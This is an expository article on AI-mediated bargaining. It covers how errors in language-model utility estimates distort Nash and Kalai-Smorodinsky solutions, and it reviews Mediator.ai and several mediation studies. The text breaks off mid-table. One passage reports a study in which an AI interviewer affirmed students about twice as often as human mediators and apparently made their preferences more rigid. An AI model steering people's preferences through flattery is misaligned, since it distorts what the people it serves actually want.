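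An example from *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which involves no language model, shows why it is fairly safe to use guesses for choosing questions. Two bidders want one item. Their values are 2 and 1 with 25 per cent probability, 4 and 3 with 35 per cent, or 6 and 5 with 40 per cent. The auctioneer posts a price and sells the item when exactly one bidder wants it. A price of 5 is most likely to sell it immediately, but if neither bidder wants it at that price, the auctioneer may have to try both 3 and 1. Starting at 5 therefore takes 1.85 rounds on average. The learned strategy starts at 3, which is less likely to sell the item immediately but provides more information, because the auctioneer can go up to 5 if both bidders want the item and down to 1 if neither does. This takes 1.65 rounds on average.

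If the probabilities are wrong, the auction may take longer, but the bidders' answers still determine who gets the item. The same would be true if a language model estimated the probabilities from what the bidders wrote.

This protection works only if the auction continues until the bidders' answers determine the outcome. The fivefold saving that Huang and colleagues report comes from stopping after two interactions, when most of the values are still guesses. Their hybrid proxy needed slightly more questions than the fixed procedure to learn a bidder's values exactly. A system that can ask only a few questions should therefore save one for the bundle the person is about to receive. Before charging Mira $300 for the tablet and stylus, the proxy could ask whether she wants them at that price.

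## How errors in utilities change a bargaining solution

Bidders in an auction can replace a model's estimates with their own answers before anyone pays, but a mediator computing a bargaining solution may have only the model's estimates of the two parties' utilities and a formula that turns them into an agreement. The usual formula is still Nash's, which *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) treats as the fairness target for AI-mediated negotiation. Some errors in the utilities don't change the agreement, while others shift most of the gains to one party.

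### Nash's solution

Rosa and Vera, two imaginary sisters, have inherited a cottage. If they can't agree how to share it, they will have to sell it, which neither wants. Under agreement A, Rosa has the cottage every summer and Vera has it for the rest of the year. Under agreement B, they alternate summers. Suppose these are their true von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, with the sale at 0.

| | Rosa | Vera | Sum | Product |
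|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement A | 90 | 20 | 110 | 1,800 |
| Agreement B | 45 | 45 | 90 | 2,025 |

Nash described a bargaining problem as the set of utility pairs that two people can reach by agreeing, together with the pair they get if they don't cooperate, the disagreement point. The set includes lotteries, because people can agree to draw lots. He assumed that the two are rational, bargain equally well and know each other's preferences, and he put three conditions on the solution:

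- No other agreement is better for both people.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both gain equally.
- Removing agreements that they would not have chosen anyway doesn't change the solution.

Since the unit and zero of each person's utility are arbitrary, the solution must not depend on them either. Only one rule satisfies all of this. It picks the agreement with the largest product of gains,

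(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂),

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the utilities at the disagreement point.

To prove it, Nash set the disagreement point at (0, 0) and chose the units so that the agreement with the largest product lies at (1, 1). No agreement's utilities can then add up to more than 2, because a lottery that mixed a small chance of such an agreement with (1, 1) would have a product above 1. All the agreements therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set whose edge is the line *u*₁ + *u*₂ = 2. The first two conditions require (1, 1) to be the solution there. By the third condition, (1, 1) is still the solution once the extra agreements are removed.

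In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4. The sum would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56.

Rescaling one person's utility cannot change the solution. If Rosa's utility *u* becomes *au* + *b*, with *a* positive, her disagreement utility *d* becomes *ad* + *b*, so her gain is

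(*au* + *b*) − (*ad* + *b*) = *a*(*u* − *d*).

Every product is then *a* times as large as before, and the same agreement still has the largest one.

Nash's rule picks the same outcome even if one sister's model inflates all her utilities by a constant factor or adds ten points to each, as long as it changes the disagreement point in the same way. A sum of utilities lacks this protection. In the shared house, tripling Ana's numbers was enough to give her the back room.

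### Errors in the disagreement point

That condition can easily fail. Suppose the model avoids the ends of the scale, as GPT-5 did when it scored clock drawings, and gives each agreement a score of 25 + 0.5*u*. The program doesn't ask the model to score the sale, because its developer has set the score for disagreement to 0.

| | Rosa's gain | Vera's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the sale left at 0 | 70 | 35 | 2,450 |
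| B, with the sale left at 0 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 2,256 |
| A, with the sale also compressed to 25 | 45 | 10 | 450 |
| B, with the sale also compressed to 25 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 506 |

A wins in the first two rows, and Vera loses her summers because of a scoring habit. B wins again in the last two rows because compressing everything evenly is a positive affine rescaling, which leaves the solution unchanged.

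The mismatch favours the agreement with the larger sum for a simple reason. A score of 25 + 0.5*u* is half of *u* + 50, so apart from the factor of a half, the error adds 50 points to every gain. If *x* and *y* are the true gains and the error adds *c* to each, the product becomes

(*x* + *c*)(*y* + *c*) = *xy* + *c*(*x* + *y*) + *c*².

The last term is the same for every agreement, but the middle term is larger when the sum of utilities is larger, and it outweighs the true product as *c* grows. Agreement B's product is 225 higher than A's but its sum is 20 lower, so A scores higher once *c* exceeds 11.25. Since the sum depends on the unit used for each person's utility, the error also makes the result depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, which Nash's rule avoids.

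If the error is *c*₁ for Rosa and *c*₂ for Vera, the product is *xy* + *c*₂*x* + *c*₁*y* + *c*₁*c*₂. An error about Vera therefore gives extra weight to Rosa's gain, so a model that exaggerates how badly Vera would do out of a sale helps Rosa. If the model places only Vera's disagreement utility too low, an error of just 5 points makes A tie with B.

The opposite error favours equal gains. If the model scores the agreements correctly but gives the sale 15 instead of a lower score, the gains are 75 and 5 under A and 30 and 30 under B, so B has the larger product, 900 against 375. If it gives the sale more than 20, A appears to leave Vera worse off than a sale and is excluded. A program has to check for losses before it multiplies, because two losses of 10 have the same product as two gains of 10.

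When the sisters can draw lots, the same mistake changes the odds. The true Nash solution is a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of B. This gives expected utilities of 35 for Vera and 63 for her sister, with a product of 2,205. With compressed scores and the sale left at 0, the chance of A rises to 84 per cent, and Vera's true expected utility falls from 35 to 24.

Random errors can also shift the result in one direction. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (Kapeller and Steinerberger, 2017) gives an example where the first party can get any utility *x* up to 1, the second can then get up to 1 − *x*/2, and the disagreement point is (0.2, 0.1). The Nash solution is (1, 0.5). If the disagreement point moves a small distance *ε* in a random direction, the first party can lose but can't gain, because she already has her maximum. On average she loses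 about 0.35*ε* and the second party gains about 0.17*ε*. The paper's example is a divorcing couple who ask a court to settle who owns a vase, but the arithmetic is the same for noise in a model's estimate. A developer should therefore average the model's estimates before computing the solution, because averaging the solutions from separate estimates would keep the bias.

The disagreement point should also have its own question, because people who describe what they want from an agreement may say little about what they would do without one, leaving the model to guess. Asking each sister about the sale, and having the model score it in the same prompt and on the same scale as the agreements, would prevent the worst mismatches. It would not correct uneven compression, where, for example, a model scores the middle of the scale correctly and avoids only the ends.

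### Curvature and attitudes to risk

An error can also bend a utility. Suppose Rosa and Vera sell the cottage's old boat and have to divide $100,000, with nothing for either if they can't agree. If both utilities are linear in money, the product *x*(100 − *x*), in thousands of dollars, is largest at 50. Now suppose the model records Rosa's utility as the square root of her money. The product is √*x*(100 − *x*), and setting its derivative to zero gives

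(100 − *x*) / (2√*x*) − √*x* = 0, so 100 − *x* = 2*x* and *x* = 33.3.

Rosa loses a third of her share, although both utility functions rank every division in the same order. If the model records her utility as *x*^*a*, with *a* at most 1, she receives *a*/(1 + *a*) of the total, so even an exponent of 0.8 costs her more than $5,000.

The product of the two utilities is largest when another thousand dollars would raise each person's utility by the same percentage. At an even split, it would raise Vera's linear utility by 2 per cent and Rosa's by only 1 per cent, so moving money from Rosa to Vera increases the product. When Rosa has 33.3 and Vera has 66.7, it would raise both utilities by 1.5 per cent, and no further transfer increases the product.

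A person with a square-root utility for money is risk-averse, and would take $25,000 for certain over a coin toss that pays either nothing or any amount less than $100,000. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates a 1981 theorem by Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler that replacing a bargainer with a more risk-averse one improves the outcome for the other side. This happens because a bargainer who holds out for more risks ending up with nothing, and a cautious person gives up more to avoid that risk.

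The theorem requires the person to be more averse to every kind of risk. Rausser and Simon found that bargainers do worse when they are more averse to risks involving a breakdown of the talks or a comparably bad deal. Someone can be more cautious about all other risks and still get better terms. During elicitation, a model can therefore answer any number of gambles between good agreements without revealing the part of the utility curve that affects this result. Suppose Rosa's gambles between $20,000 and $100,000 all fit a straight line. Her gain over no agreement could be *x*, which gives her 50, or, if even a small share is far better for her than nothing, *x* + 30, which gives her 35. At least one gamble should therefore have disagreement as its bad outcome.

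The theorem also assumes that the outcome of an agreement is certain. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, showed that risk aversion can help a party when an agreement might leave that party worse off than no agreement. If the sisters were bargaining over a business venture that could lose money, the more cautious one would need better terms to take part.

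Ratings leave out attitudes to risk, so they can't replace lottery-based utilities here. If Rosa's ratings rise in a straight line with money, she gets 50 however cautious she is. If her ratings were first converted the way medical researchers convert health ratings, she would get about 45, which suggests an error of about 5.

One could object that a fair mediator shouldn't give Rosa less because she is nervous about gambling. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, distinguishes between using a bargaining rule to predict what rational negotiators would agree to and using it as an arbitrator's advice. Risk aversion clearly belongs in a prediction but is harder to defend in advice, where one could reasonably use ratings for both sisters. But the average of two outcomes' ratings needn't equal the value of a coin toss between those outcomes,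 so Nash's argument, which relies on lotteries, would no longer support the result.

### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Nash's third condition, that removing unchosen agreements doesn't change the solution, has drawn criticism since the 1950s. Under his rule, adding possible agreements can leave one party worse off. In an example from Kapeller and Steinerberger, a larger set of agreements moves the Nash solution from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.65), so the second party's utility falls even though every old agreement is still available.

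Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced that condition with one that rules out such losses: if the options expand and the other party's best outcome stays the same, a person must not end up worse off. The resulting solution gives both people the same share of their largest possible gain,

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) / (*m*₁ − *d*₁) = (*u*₂ − *d*₂) / (*m*₂ − *d*₂),

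where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the highest utilities each could get from an agreement that the other would still accept. It is the best point at which the two shares are equal. Rescaling one person's utility multiplies the top and bottom of her fraction by the same number, so the solution is scale invariant too.

This solution still depends on the curvature of the utility function. When the model records Rosa's utility for money as a square root, she receives 38.2 instead of the 33.3 she would get under Nash's solution, but risk aversion is again a disadvantage.

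The cottage example can also include agreement C, under which Vera buys Rosa out for exactly what Rosa would get from a sale. Rosa's utility is then 0 and Vera's is 50. If the sisters can draw lots, the two solutions happen to coincide on the true utilities, but errors affect them very differently. On the true utilities, both give a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of B. Rosa's expected utility is then 63 out of a possible 90 and Vera's is 35 out of a possible 50, which is 70 per cent for each.

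| | Chance of A under Nash | Chance of A under Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| True utilities | 40% | 40% |
| Agreements compressed, sale left at 0 | 84% | 48% |
| Vera's score for C 15 points too high | 40% | 22% |

The mismatched disagreement point distorts the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution much less here, because the extra points raise both the gain and the largest possible gain. In the example with the random shifts, the solution's average error for the first party is also far smaller, at about 0.115*ε*². If *ε* is 0.05, that is 0.0003, compared with 0.018 under Nash.

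The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends on the score of each person's favourite agreement, even if nobody would choose that agreement. Overrating C makes Vera appear further from her best outcome, so the solution gives her more to compensate. The same error doesn't change the Nash solution, which satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected. Nash's rule may therefore be safer if a model scores favourites unreliably, and Kalai-Smorodinsky may be safer if it scores disagreement unreliably. A mediator could compute both solutions and check the scores more closely when they differ a lot.

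*Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) argues for a third rule, which picks the outcome with the highest sum of utilities after scaling each person's utility from 0 at disagreement to 1 at their best outcome. When an arbitrator must give an indivisible item to one of two people, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky both prescribe a coin toss, but an arbitrator who follows von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms can't strictly prefer the toss to both of its results. Peitler's rule is scale invariant, but small errors in the utilities can greatly change the outcome it picks. On the sisters' true utilities, A and B both score 1.4, so the slightest error in the model's numbers would break the tie.

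### The gain from exaggeration

People may also misreport their utilities on purpose. Under a scale-invariant rule, claiming to care ten times as much doesn't change the outcome, so Rosa would have to change the shape of her reported utility function instead. Kıbrıs analyzes a tariff game in which each side can report a linear or a square-root utility. If the same game is used to divide $100,000, Rosa gets these amounts.

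| | Vera reports linear | Vera reports square root |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa reports linear | $50,000 | $66,700 |
| Rosa reports square root | $33,300 | $50,000 |

Whatever Vera reports, Rosa gets more by reporting a linear utility, and the same is true for Vera. Crawford and Varian (1979) proved this in general in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, according to Kıbrıs. When everybody knows that both people want more, each does best to report the least risk-averse utility that the rules allow, and they divide a single good equally. If Rosa really has a square-root utility, reporting a linear one raises her share from a third to a half. But the reports then contain no information about anyone's attitude to risk, so there was no point in eliciting it.

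With several goods, people can also misreport which ones they want, and no single report is always best. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied this case for a class of solutions that includes Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. He showed that one possible result of the misreporting is the division the two people would reach by buying the goods with equal incomes at market-clearing prices, given their true utilities. Strategic reports therefore needn't lead to a bad division, although each person has to work out the best response to the other's report.

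People can gain by misreporting their utilities even when each item is worth either 0 or 1 to them. In one such example from *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020), a person who misreports raises her expected utility under Nash's rule from 1/2 to 11/20.

Exaggeration is easier when a language model infers the utility curve from how people describe themselves. Someone who honestly writes that she can't bear the thought of the talks failing would look risk-averse and get worse terms. Someone who writes that half the money is almost useless to her could do better than if she reported linear utility. If the program considers no lotteries and records her utility as *x*², she gets two-thirds of the total. People can also exaggerate their disagreement points. With linear utilities, Rosa's share is 50 + (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2, so she gains $500 for every $1,000 by which she overstates what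 she could get without Vera. Nobody can document an attitude to risk, though a mediator can ask for evidence of an outside offer.

### Bargaining without utilities

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that, for two people and a continuous range of agreements, no reasonable rule that takes only utilities as input can depend on each person's ranking alone. Such a rule would have been convenient because curvature is so hard to measure. Kıbrıs illustrates the argument with a simple division. One person gets a share *t* and the other gets 1 − *t*, and these shares are their utilities, so every pair adds up to 1. Relabeling the utilities as √*t* and 1 − √*t* doesn't change how either person ranks the divisions. Every pair still adds up to 1, so the set of possible pairs is identical, and a rule that uses only this set must pick the same pair both times. If it picks (0.5, 0.5), then *t* is 0.5 under the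 first labels and 0.25 under the second, though nobody's preferences have changed. The only rules that avoid this contradiction give one person everything or always choose disagreement.

Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, get around the problem by also using the decision itself. Their mediator starts from some proposal and asks in which direction each person would most like to change it. Each direction is an arrow of length 1, so it shows how the person trades off the issues against each other but not how strongly she feels. The mediator also needs each person's ideal decision, and the proposal then moves according to

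*x*_new = *x* + *α* Σ_*i* (distance from *x* to person *i*'s ideal) × (person *i*'s direction),

where *α* is the size of the step. People whose ideal is further away have more influence.

Suppose the sisters are deciding how many weeks a year to rent out the cottage, and Rosa wants 12 and Vera 2. At a proposal of 10 weeks, Rosa is 2 weeks from her ideal and Vera is 8 weeks from hers, so the proposal moves down. It settles at 7, where each sister is 5 weeks from her ideal. If the process used only the direction each sister wants to move, the two directions would cancel at any number between 2 and 12, and the process would stop wherever it began.

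Gupta and colleagues compare this method with the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions in a game where one person wants a number near 0 and the other wants it near 1. Their costs are *x*² and (1 − *x*)², and each has a cost of 1 if they fail to agree. All three methods choose 0.5. If the first person's cost becomes *x*⁴, she still ranks the numbers the same way, but the Nash solution moves to about 0.60 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to 0.62. The new method stays at 0.5 because her direction and her ideal haven't changed. Since the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions differ between these two games even though all the directions are identical, no procedure that uses only directions can always find either solution.

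If the costs are convex and differentiable, and the possible decisions form a convex set, the process has a resting point. At any resting point, no small change would benefit everybody. If the costs are strictly convex, no change of any size from there could make one person better off without hurting another. To prove that the process always reaches a resting point, Gupta and colleagues need strong convexity, meaning that costs curve upwards at some minimum rate everywhere. They also need a limit on how sharply the costs curve, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. The method treats people symmetrically, and if there is only one resting point, it also satisfies Nash's condition about unchosen agreements. The proofs don't cover a choice between a few separate packages such as A, B and C, where small changes aren't possible.

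Ignoring the shape of utilities has drawbacks. In the example about weeks, the result is 7 even if Vera hardly cares and Rosa cares a great deal. The result also depends on how the mediator describes the decision. Suppose two people share a 120-kilometre drive, and one wants to go at 60 kilometres an hour and the other at 120. The midpoint is 90. If the mediator instead asks how long the drive should take, their ideals are two hours and one hour, and the midpoint of an hour and a half means a speed of 80.

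The formula doesn't contain the disagreement point either. This removes one source of error, but it also means that the result can be worse for someone than no agreement. If Vera would rather sell the cottage than rent it out for more than five weeks, she should reject the result of 7 weeks. A mediator therefore has to ask both people whether they prefer the final proposal to no agreement.

*Sequential Resource Trading Using Comparison-Based Gradient Estimation* (Murthy, Karabag and Topcu, 2024) describes an earlier method that does protect both sides. One party offers small trades and the other accepts or rejects them. The algorithm offers only trades that benefit the proposer, so every accepted trade leaves both better off. Each rejection rules out about half of the directions the responder might favour, and the algorithm adjusts its next offer accordingly. In a study with human participants,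 it got more trades accepted with fewer offers than competing methods when the two sides wanted much the same resources. Gupta and colleagues object that such a process stops immediately if no trade helps both sides, however unequal the starting point. In the cottage example, any starting point between 2 and 12 weeks would remain unchanged.

### Could a model supply directions?

A mediator can estimate a direction by asking yes-or-no questions about small changes, which avoids rating scales. Gupta and colleagues tested this with ten simulated investors who shared a portfolio of 5 to 50 stocks. More questions gave more accurate results, and portfolios with more stocks needed more questions. Even with few questions, the median result was closer than the starting portfolio to the result from exact directions, though this is a weak test. The process could run for 1,000 steps, so at ten questions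 per step an investor might have to answer 10,000 questions. No person would answer that many, so a language-model proxy would have to answer them instead.

Some evidence suggests that models would be better at comparing agreements than at scoring them separately. *MENLO* (2025) had models judge how native-like written responses were in 47 languages. Showing two responses together improved the models' accuracy at picking the better one by up to 18 percentage points over scoring each alone. The models gave scores in both conditions, so the benefit came from seeing the responses side by side. A mediator who needs utilities could get the same benefit by putting all the agreements in one prompt. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), models used as speech judges consistently preferred richer content when they compared two recordings, though this could be a bias they share. Their separate scores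 showed no consistent advantage for richer content.

Wojtowicz and colleagues chose comparisons for a similar reason when they built their film and dilemma profiles. They had a model make about 30 comparisons per option, kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when the two options swapped places, and fitted scores to them. They considered direct scores from 0 to 5 faster but more likely to drift from one option to the next.

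However, the comparisons used to estimate a direction are unusually hard because the two options must be close together, and models' judgments are least stable on close pairs. Bigger changes would be easier to judge but would give a less accurate direction, since a person's trade-offs can change between the two options. Several of the estimation methods that Gupta and colleagues cite tolerate random mistakes, but not a consistent misreading of Vera's wishes. A model's choices also may not come from a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that several orderings predict a model's choices better than one does.

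Asking the model to state the direction outright would make the questions unnecessary, but the trade-offs would still be uncertain. The two sets of weights that fitted Leila's message about flats give different directions. Counting only the ride and the second room, one direction is 27 degrees from the ride axis and the other is 39 degrees. A model can probably tell from a message whether Vera wants more or fewer summer weeks, but how many winter weeks she would give up for each summer week is as uncertain when the model states a direction as when it states a utility.

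The ideal decision may be easier to get right, since people often say what they would like best. But if the model puts Rosa's ideal at 16 weeks instead of 12, the result moves from 7 to 9. Rosa could get the same result by claiming to want 16, because the method resists only exaggeration about how much she cares. No published study appears to have compared the agreements reached when a language model supplies directions with those reached when it supplies utilities for the same people.

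## Mediation systems that use elicited preferences

Mediator.ai, an online service launched in April 2026, uses a language model to estimate two parties' utilities, then applies Nash's formula to find an agreement. Researchers have tested parts of this process, such as interviewing one party before the talks or inferring preferences from what negotiators say.

### How Mediator.ai works

The developer, who posts on the forum Hacker News as sanity, explains the idea in the launch post *Mediator.ai*. Eight years earlier, the developer had hired a mediator for a prenuptial agreement and felt there was no systematic way to produce the final text. Nash's solution seemed to offer one, but it needs a utility function from each party, and even experts struggle to write one for a complicated deal. The developer thinks that language models are poor at estimating utilities directly but good at comparing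 draft agreements, and that a program can estimate utilities from those comparisons.

A language model interviews each party separately about what they want. A genetic algorithm then searches for an agreement that everybody is likely to accept. It keeps a set of draft agreements, drops those with low scores, and makes new ones by altering and combining the rest. A draft scores well if the product of the parties' estimated gains is high.

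In an invented example on the website, Maya and Daniel run a bakery and had agreed to share it equally. Daniel has since taken another job, and Maya now wants 70 per cent. The system proposes 60 per cent for her and lets Daniel return to half if he recommits to the business. Some Hacker News readers objected that this looks like splitting the difference, and that Daniel's other job had been paying the rent on the flat he shares with Maya. The rent can affect the proposal only if one of them mentions it or the model asks about it.

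Another reader objected that Nash's rule favours people who can easily do without a deal. Others replied that the rule only reflects the power the parties already have. Both points are correct, so users should know that an agreement the system labels fair depends partly on who could more easily walk away.

The launch post reports no test of the estimated utilities against users' own judgements, and none seems to have been published since.

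### Turning comparisons into gains

The program has to compare drafts with "no agreement" as well as with each other, because comparisons between drafts alone don't measure each party's gain over the disagreement point. If it instead set the scores to add up to zero, as people often do with Bradley-Terry scores, some drafts would count as losses even if both parties would gladly sign any of them.

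Even then, if the model always prefers every draft to no agreement, the program has to choose how large a gap in utility to put between the drafts and no agreement. As in the example of the sisters' cottage, too large a gap would make Nash's rule favour the agreement with the larger sum of utilities. The program could measure the gap by asking, for instance, whether Rosa would rather have alternate summers for certain or a gamble between every summer and a sale.

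The model also has to judge from a person's words how strongly they feel. *MIND* (2026), a system of agents that negotiate travel plans, prompts each agent to rate the other side's priority from 1 to 10, with 9 or 10 for words like "must" and 1 to 4 for words like "prefer". The agent should give way if the other side seems to care more. A rule like this favours people who write emphatically. Calling everything essential wouldn't help under Nash's formula, but someone who calls only the disputed issue essential could get a better deal, whether or not it matters that much to them.

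People can also overstate what they would get without a deal. The developer accepts that this could get them better terms, but says it could also lead the other side to reject an agreement that would have benefited both. Honest people may leave things out too. Someone who demands $50,000 may mainly want an apology, and if the interview doesn't uncover this, drafts that include an apology will score too low.

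Searching through many drafts makes errors in the estimates worse. Suppose 100 drafts are equally good for Vera, and the model's score for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The draft with the highest score will be overrated by about 12.5 points on average, because the search selects the draft with the largest error in its favor. A genetic algorithm's drafts resemble one another, so the real effect of random errors would be smaller. But if the model overrates drafts that contain a certain phrase, that phrase will spread from one round to the next. Scoring the last few drafts again with fresh comparisons would correct the random part of the error. Correcting the systematic part would require scores from another model or, better, from the parties themselves.

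### An interview before the negotiation

Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, tested only the pre-mediation interview, the private talk that mediators often have with each party before the joint session. In the experiment, 38 students imagined that they had to agree with two roommates on chores, quiet hours and guests. Each student prepared by talking for 8 to 10 minutes, 20 of them with a system built on GPT-4o and 18 with professional human mediators.

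One part of the system held the conversation while another rated the student on eleven scales from 1 to 5. Three scales measured how important chores, guests and quiet hours were to the student. The rest measured feelings and attitudes, such as frustration and trust in the mediator. The system's predictions had a root mean square error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.95 for the human mediators.

Both figures are hard to judge without a simple benchmark. If the students' own answers were spread evenly over 3, 4 and 5, always predicting 4 would give an error of 0.82, which is lower than the human mediators' error. The system and the mediators also talked to different students, so the difference could come from the questions they asked, how they interpreted the answers or how they used the scale. Having human mediators rate students from transcripts of the system's conversations would show whether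 the model interprets the same answers better.

Ratings of importance also contain less information than the utilities that a bargaining solution needs. A student who rates quiet hours 5 and guests 3 hasn't said how many evenings with guests she would accept in exchange for an earlier quiet hour. The ratings also don't cover what happens if the roommates can't agree. The study is therefore encouraging evidence that a model can identify which issues matter to someone after a short conversation, but it doesn't test whether the model can estimate how much someone would prefer one set of house rules to another. No negotiation followed, so the study also can't show whether the lower error would lead to better agreements.

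### A dispute over a basketball jersey

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, September 2026) reports a trial of negotiation with a mediator present. The 164 participants, recruited online, each played the seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. GPT-4o played the buyer, who wanted a refund because they believed the seller had sent the wrong jersey. Each side had posted a negative review of the other, and each could ask for an apology.

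The sellers first divided 100 points among the four issues by how much each mattered to them. They were then randomly assigned to negotiate with an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. The human mediators were online workers without special training. For the AI mediator, GPT-5 mini decided when to intervene and GPT-5 wrote the message.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
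| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human novice | 50 | 58.0% |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Outcome quality gives slightly better evidence for the AI. Hale and Gratch added up the points both sides earned, counting zero if either walked away. When the two sides cared about different issues, and so had more to gain from trade-offs, they tended to earn more joint points with the AI mediator than with a human one. This interaction just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.056).

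The AI mediator also seemed to calm the sellers. After its messages, the average score for negative emotion in their replies fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score for positive emotion rose from 0.09 to 0.14. Neither score changed significantly after human mediators' messages. But GPT-4.1 assigned these scores, and they matched human ratings only moderately for anger (a correlation of 0.58) and hardly at all for sadness (0.10) and fear (0.03).

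These results are not evidence about elicitation, because both the AI and the human mediators could see how each side had divided its points. The AI may have made better use of those numbers. It suggested a trade-off at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. A trial of the whole process would give the AI only what the disputants say and measure how much of its advantage remains.

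In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, an earlier study by much of the same team (Hale, Kim and colleagues), 71 observers preferred GPT-4's intervention in a recorded dispute and 35 preferred a novice's. Observers' approval is weaker evidence than the outcomes of live disputes, where the AI's effect on the agreement rate was too small to distinguish from chance.

### What walking away is worth

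The trial's scoring also shows how easily a system can get the disagreement point wrong. On average, sellers gave about 39 points to avoiding a refund, 30 to having the buyer's review removed, 16 to keeping their own review up and 15 to an apology. The buyer's points were 57 for a refund, 16 for having the seller's review removed, 14 for keeping its own review up and 13 for an apology. A partial refund gave each side half its points for the refund issue.

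Hale and Gratch scored a walk-away as zero for both sides. This makes sense for the participants, who lost their bonus if they walked away. But within the story, a seller who walks away keeps the money and leaves their own review up, which they value at 39 + 16 = 55 points. The buyer's review also stays up, which the buyer values at 14 points.

The study didn't compute Nash solutions, but its point values make it possible to do so. In both agreements below, the buyer removes its review, the seller's review stays up, and both parties apologise.

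| | Buyer | Seller | Product if no deal is worth 0 to both | Product if no deal is worth 14 and 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund | 70 | 61 | 4,270 | 336 |
| Partial refund | 41.5 | 80.5 | 3,341 | 701 |

Nash's rule picks the full refund if failing to reach a deal is valued at zero, and the partial refund if failing to reach a deal has the value the story implies. A mediator who knew exactly how each side had divided its points could still propose the wrong refund by getting that value wrong.

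### Preferences that change during a dispute

Hale and Gratch asked participants to state their preferences again after the dispute, and the average rank correlation with their earlier answers was only 0.58. If the correlation was calculated separately for each person, that is about the same as someone swapping their first and second priorities and also their third and fourth. A proxy given a seller's exact initial priorities would often be using outdated ones by the end of the dispute.

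Some of the difference is probably noise, since people reversed a quarter of their choices between life stories without any dispute in between. A control group that stated its preferences twice without negotiating would show how much of the difference is noise. Some sellers may also have decided afterwards that they had wanted what they got. But real changes are likely too, because a dispute gives people new information. A seller who learns that the buyer will remove the review in return for a refund may start to care less about the money.

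The interview can also change what people want. In Bergen and Kraus's study, 36.6 per cent of the system's messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 18.9 per cent of the human mediators'. Students who talked to the system then rated the issues slightly more important than before, by 0.20 points on average, while those who talked to a human mediator rated them 0.36 points less important. Bergen and Kraus see this as a sign that the system's approval made students less flexible, but they report no significance test for the difference.

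The researchers then told the model to affirm less and to challenge vague answers. In a new group of 22 students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8 per cent. They don't report whether importance ratings still rose.

Even a small effect like this could matter for a bargaining solution. If the interview makes Rosa more attached to her summers, the model may record that stronger preference correctly but treat it as one she had all along. Asking about her priorities before and after the interview would reveal the change. It wouldn't settle which answer to use, because people can change their minds for good reasons, such as hearing the other side's view. The safest approach is to ask again shortly before anyone signs, when the person knows what is on offer.

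### Reading preferences from the negotiation itself

A system can also keep updating its estimates of people's preferences as they talk and make offers. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues tested this in April 2026 with six agents running on GPT-4.1 (*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*). The agents played parties such as a mayor, a labour union and an environmental group, who had to agree on plans for a sports facility. Each party had a private score for every option on five issues and a minimum total it would accept. Only three of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to all six parties.

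The estimator considers many hypotheses about another party. Each consists of a set of weights for the issues and a pattern of preferences over the options. With 120 possible rankings of the issues and 720 patterns, there are 86,400 combinations. Under a hypothesis *h*, the utility of a deal *d* is a weighted sum, Û(*d*; *h*), and the probability that the party would offer this deal in round *t* is proportional to

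exp[−(Û(*d*; *h*) − *u*′(*t*))² / 2*σ*²],

where *u*′(*t*) is the utility the party is assumed to aim for in that round. This target falls over time as the party makes concessions.

A language model also turns each message into simple signals, such as "prefers issue *x*". The probability of this signal under *h* is the issue's share of the total weight, *w*_*x* / Σ*w*. Bayes' rule then multiplies the two probabilities by the previous probability of the hypothesis.

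Suppose Rosa's agent thinks Vera's weights for summer weeks, running costs and the garden are equally likely to be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 (the first hypothesis) or 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 (the second). Vera says that the running costs matter to her. She is twice as likely to say this under the second hypothesis, so its probability rises from 50 to 67 per cent. She then offers a deal worth 0.9 to her under the first hypothesis and 0.7 under the second, when the agent expects her to aim for 0.9. With *σ* = 0.2, the offer is only 0.61 times as likely under the second hypothesis, so the probability of that hypothesis falls to 55 per cent, partly offsetting what the agent inferred from her words.

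Konishi and colleagues ran 500 negotiations with each method. Without any explicit estimation, all six parties agreed in 37 per cent of them.

| How agents estimated preferences | Full agreement, only the leader estimates | Full agreement, all six estimate |
|---|---|---|
| From offers and language | 46% | 62% |
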